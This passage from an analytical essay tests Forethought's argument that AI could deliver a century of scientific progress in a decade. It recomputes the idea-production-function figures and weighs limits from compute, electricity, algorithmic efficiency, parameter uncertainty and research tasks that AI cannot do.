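| 3: compute alone | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 3: algorithms improve at 0.22 | 11% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 4: compute alone | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4: algorithms fade from 0.60 | 7.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% |

Lowering λ to 0.75 cuts the long-run pace by a quarter. It makes no difference to case 4 without algorithms, because λ drops out of the equation when research input is constant.

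Keeping people's share at one half matters more, since it roughly halves the pace in the first three cases. This column assumes that AI can't do some research tasks. If AI could do everything that human researchers do, AI researchers growing 2.5× a year would go from half of research input to 71% in a single year, and the results would soon match the first column. The column is still fairly optimistic, because it assumes that extra AI work can always make up for some of the scarce human work.

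Technology growing at a continuous rate of 59% a year would double every 14 months. No economy has come anywhere near that rate, so the highest figures in the table are better read as products of the equation than as forecasts.

### The case for a century of progress in ten years

Forethought's paper, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the fullest argument that AI will speed up discovery enormously even after compute growth slows. The argument has four steps.

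1. AI research effort is growing about 25× a year (2.5× from compute and 10× from efficiency), and human effort about 4%.
2. At some point, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades, AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. From then on, total effort grows at roughly the AI rate.
3. Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it.
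4. Even if AI progress slows a lot, effort grows far more than 600-fold.

The 600-fold figure comes from the same idea production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With these values, technology grows 1.25% a year when human research effort grows 4% a year. Making discovery ten times as fast immediately requires a 21.5-fold jump in research effort (10^(1/0.75)). To hold that pace for ten years, effort must also grow ten times as fast as before, or 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620.

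That is an underestimate, because the 40% is a continuous rate. Effort has to grow 49% a year, for a total increase of about 1,200-fold. If effort grows at a steady rate from the first day instead of jumping, it must multiply by 2.2 every year, ending about 2,700 times as large. Forethought gives this rate as roughly one doubling a year, but by the equation, yearly doublings would produce only about 81 years' worth of progress.

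None of this undermines the argument if the fourth step is right. In its conservative case, Forethought assumes that a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Algorithms still improve 2.5× a year, and the compute for running models doubles every year, so AI research effort grows 5× a year, or ten million-fold in a decade. (The paper's text also gives ten billion-fold if compute scaling halts, but the table and notes support the smaller number.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation directly gives about 280.

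They also consider research that needs laboratories as well as thought. Salaries make up about 70% of American research spending, so they assume that a 1% increase in thinking raises research input by only 0.7% when equipment and physical labour stay constant. Thinking must then grow 43% faster to have the same effect, which raises the required growth from 600-fold to about 10,000-fold. With the corrected figure of 2,700 instead of 600, the required growth is about 80,000-fold, which is still less than a hundredth of the conservative case.

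The argument also holds if discoveries take a few years to follow from research, because the decade of fast progress would still happen, only later. Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

### Can research effort keep growing fivefold a year?

The first weakness is that the conservative case assumes a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, yet assumes the compute for running models grows 1,000-fold. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the same power would support only 29 times as much compute after ten years. Growing 1,000-fold would therefore take about 35 times as much electricity, some of which could be used to train larger models.

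The 2.5× a year for algorithms is also a gain in training efficiency. The square-root rule in the paper's notes converts it to a gain of only about 1.6× a year in running models. With that change alone, research effort would grow 3.2× a year and still produce about 176 years' worth of progress.

The compute assumption matters more. If spending grows only 3% a year and chips improve 30%, compute for running models rises about 19-fold in a decade instead of 1,000-fold. The table uses Forethought's values for λ and β, with AI doing all the research.

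| Growth in AI research effort | Each year | In ten years | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's conservative case | 5× | 10 million-fold | 280 years' worth |
| Case 2 compute, algorithms improve at 0.60 | 2.4× | 7,500-fold | 120 years' worth |
| Case 2 compute, algorithms improve at 0.26 | 1.7× | 250-fold | 57 years' worth |
| Case 2 compute, no better algorithms | 1.3× | 19-fold | 25 years' worth |

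On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires algorithms to improve at about 0.50 a year for ten years after compute spending levels off, a rate between the low and middle estimates. So when compute growth slows, the forecast holds only if algorithmic progress slows much less.

AI systems could keep improving through a feedback loop in software. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that AI systems improving their own algorithms would make progress accelerate, in which case it expects research effort to keep growing 25× a year. In Tadepalli's simulations, published a year and a half later, progress accelerates without more compute 49% of the time. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with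 the fastest.

Unlike the original, the current web edition of Forethought's paper cautions that returns to larger training runs seem to be diminishing faster than before. It adds that the newer gains from training models to reason must also eventually slow, in line with the compute available for training.

### Beta was measured in a slow world

Bloom and colleagues estimated β from 85 years in which American research effort grew about 4% a year. In the conservative case, research effort grows about 40 times as fast, comparing continuous growth rates. Nothing in the historical record shows whether the same equation holds at that speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strengths of the links in such models may change, so acceleration at one time doesn't guarantee acceleration later.

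In Forethought's notes, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a model they credit to Trammell, in which researchers take on the work that is easiest to divide up first, so each further increase in their number helps less. The pace of discovery is proportional to the logarithm of research effort, and past discoveries don't make new ones harder. The model matches today's economy at λ = 0.75 and a pace of 1.5% a year. When research effort then rises ten million-fold, the pace reaches only 19.6% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find.

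The result is weaker than that, because the pace reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, the pace averages about 10.6%, so the decade delivers about 70 years' worth of progress. With β restored to 2.4, it delivers about 35. The logarithm is only one possible formula, and nobody has evidence that it is the right one. For small changes from today's effort, it gives almost exactly the same response as the standard equation, but for the same enormous increase it gives about an eighth as much progress. Past data isn't enough to distinguish the two formulas.

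The error could also go the other way, if AI systems combine existing ideas more easily than people do and β is lower for them.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that unexpectedly difficult research is very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth. Its argument relies on multiplying cheap AI workers, so it gives a reason to expect fast economic growth but doesn't show that discovery would speed up.

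### How much room is left for efficiency?

Forethought argues that AI algorithms are very far from their maximum efficiency. A human brain does roughly 10^24 operations by adulthood, so a model that needed 10^29 operations of training to match a person would have learned about 100,000 times less efficiently. Even the brain is probably not the limit, because the rules that work best for training AI models imply that it should learn from about 10,000 times as much data as anyone sees in a lifetime.

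At 10× a year, as in some forecasts, even a gap of 100,000× would close in five years. It would take 19 years at the middle rate of 0.60 and 44 years at the low rate of 0.26. This limit therefore hardly affects the four cases over a decade, but it is a serious problem for extending the 25× trend that far. The comparison is also about learning, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a trained model. Nobody has a comparably clear estimate of how far that requirement could fall.

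Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that exponential models can still be useful when growth has a ceiling. Many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off in an S-shaped curve, and an exponential can describe the early part very well. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, the model could correctly predict most of the growth before failing at the end.

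He is more concerned about generation time, the time one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. Progress would probably stop accelerating once developers can't shorten the rounds any further. A round might take days in software. In laboratory science, a round can include growing cells, building a prototype or running a clinical trial, and many of the delays can't shrink much however many AI researchers are available.

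### Tasks that AI can't do

Forethought offers three replies to the objection that research needs physical work. First, progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could bring the average across all fields to a century's worth, even if medicine made no progress. Second, with so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each scarce experiment and analysing its results. Third, AI researchers could study a subject for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes and work on many fields at once.

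The second reply is the strongest, since much laboratory work today is repetitive or badly planned. The first is doubtful because, as the paper acknowledges in a note, a fast-improving sector can shrink as a share of the economy, so average progress across fields doesn't translate directly into TFP. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a sector that innovates slowly also holds back the sectors that depend on its inventions, which in turn hold back others. For example, better battery theory is of little use until someone can manufacture the battery.

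Even with unlimited chips, the tasks left to people would cap total research input. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a 2,700-fold increase in that input. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can make up for another, reaching that increase would take AI that can do about 95% of research tasks. If AI could do only 80%, research input could rise at most about 62-fold.

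In fields with more physical work, it is probably harder to substitute one task for another, so the cap would be lower still. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that the bottlenecks to the real-world effects of very capable AI have mostly not received the detailed study they deserve. Until someone estimates the share of research tasks that AI can do in chemistry, medicine and engineering, as Tadepalli did for software, this will remain the hardest objection to answer with numbers.
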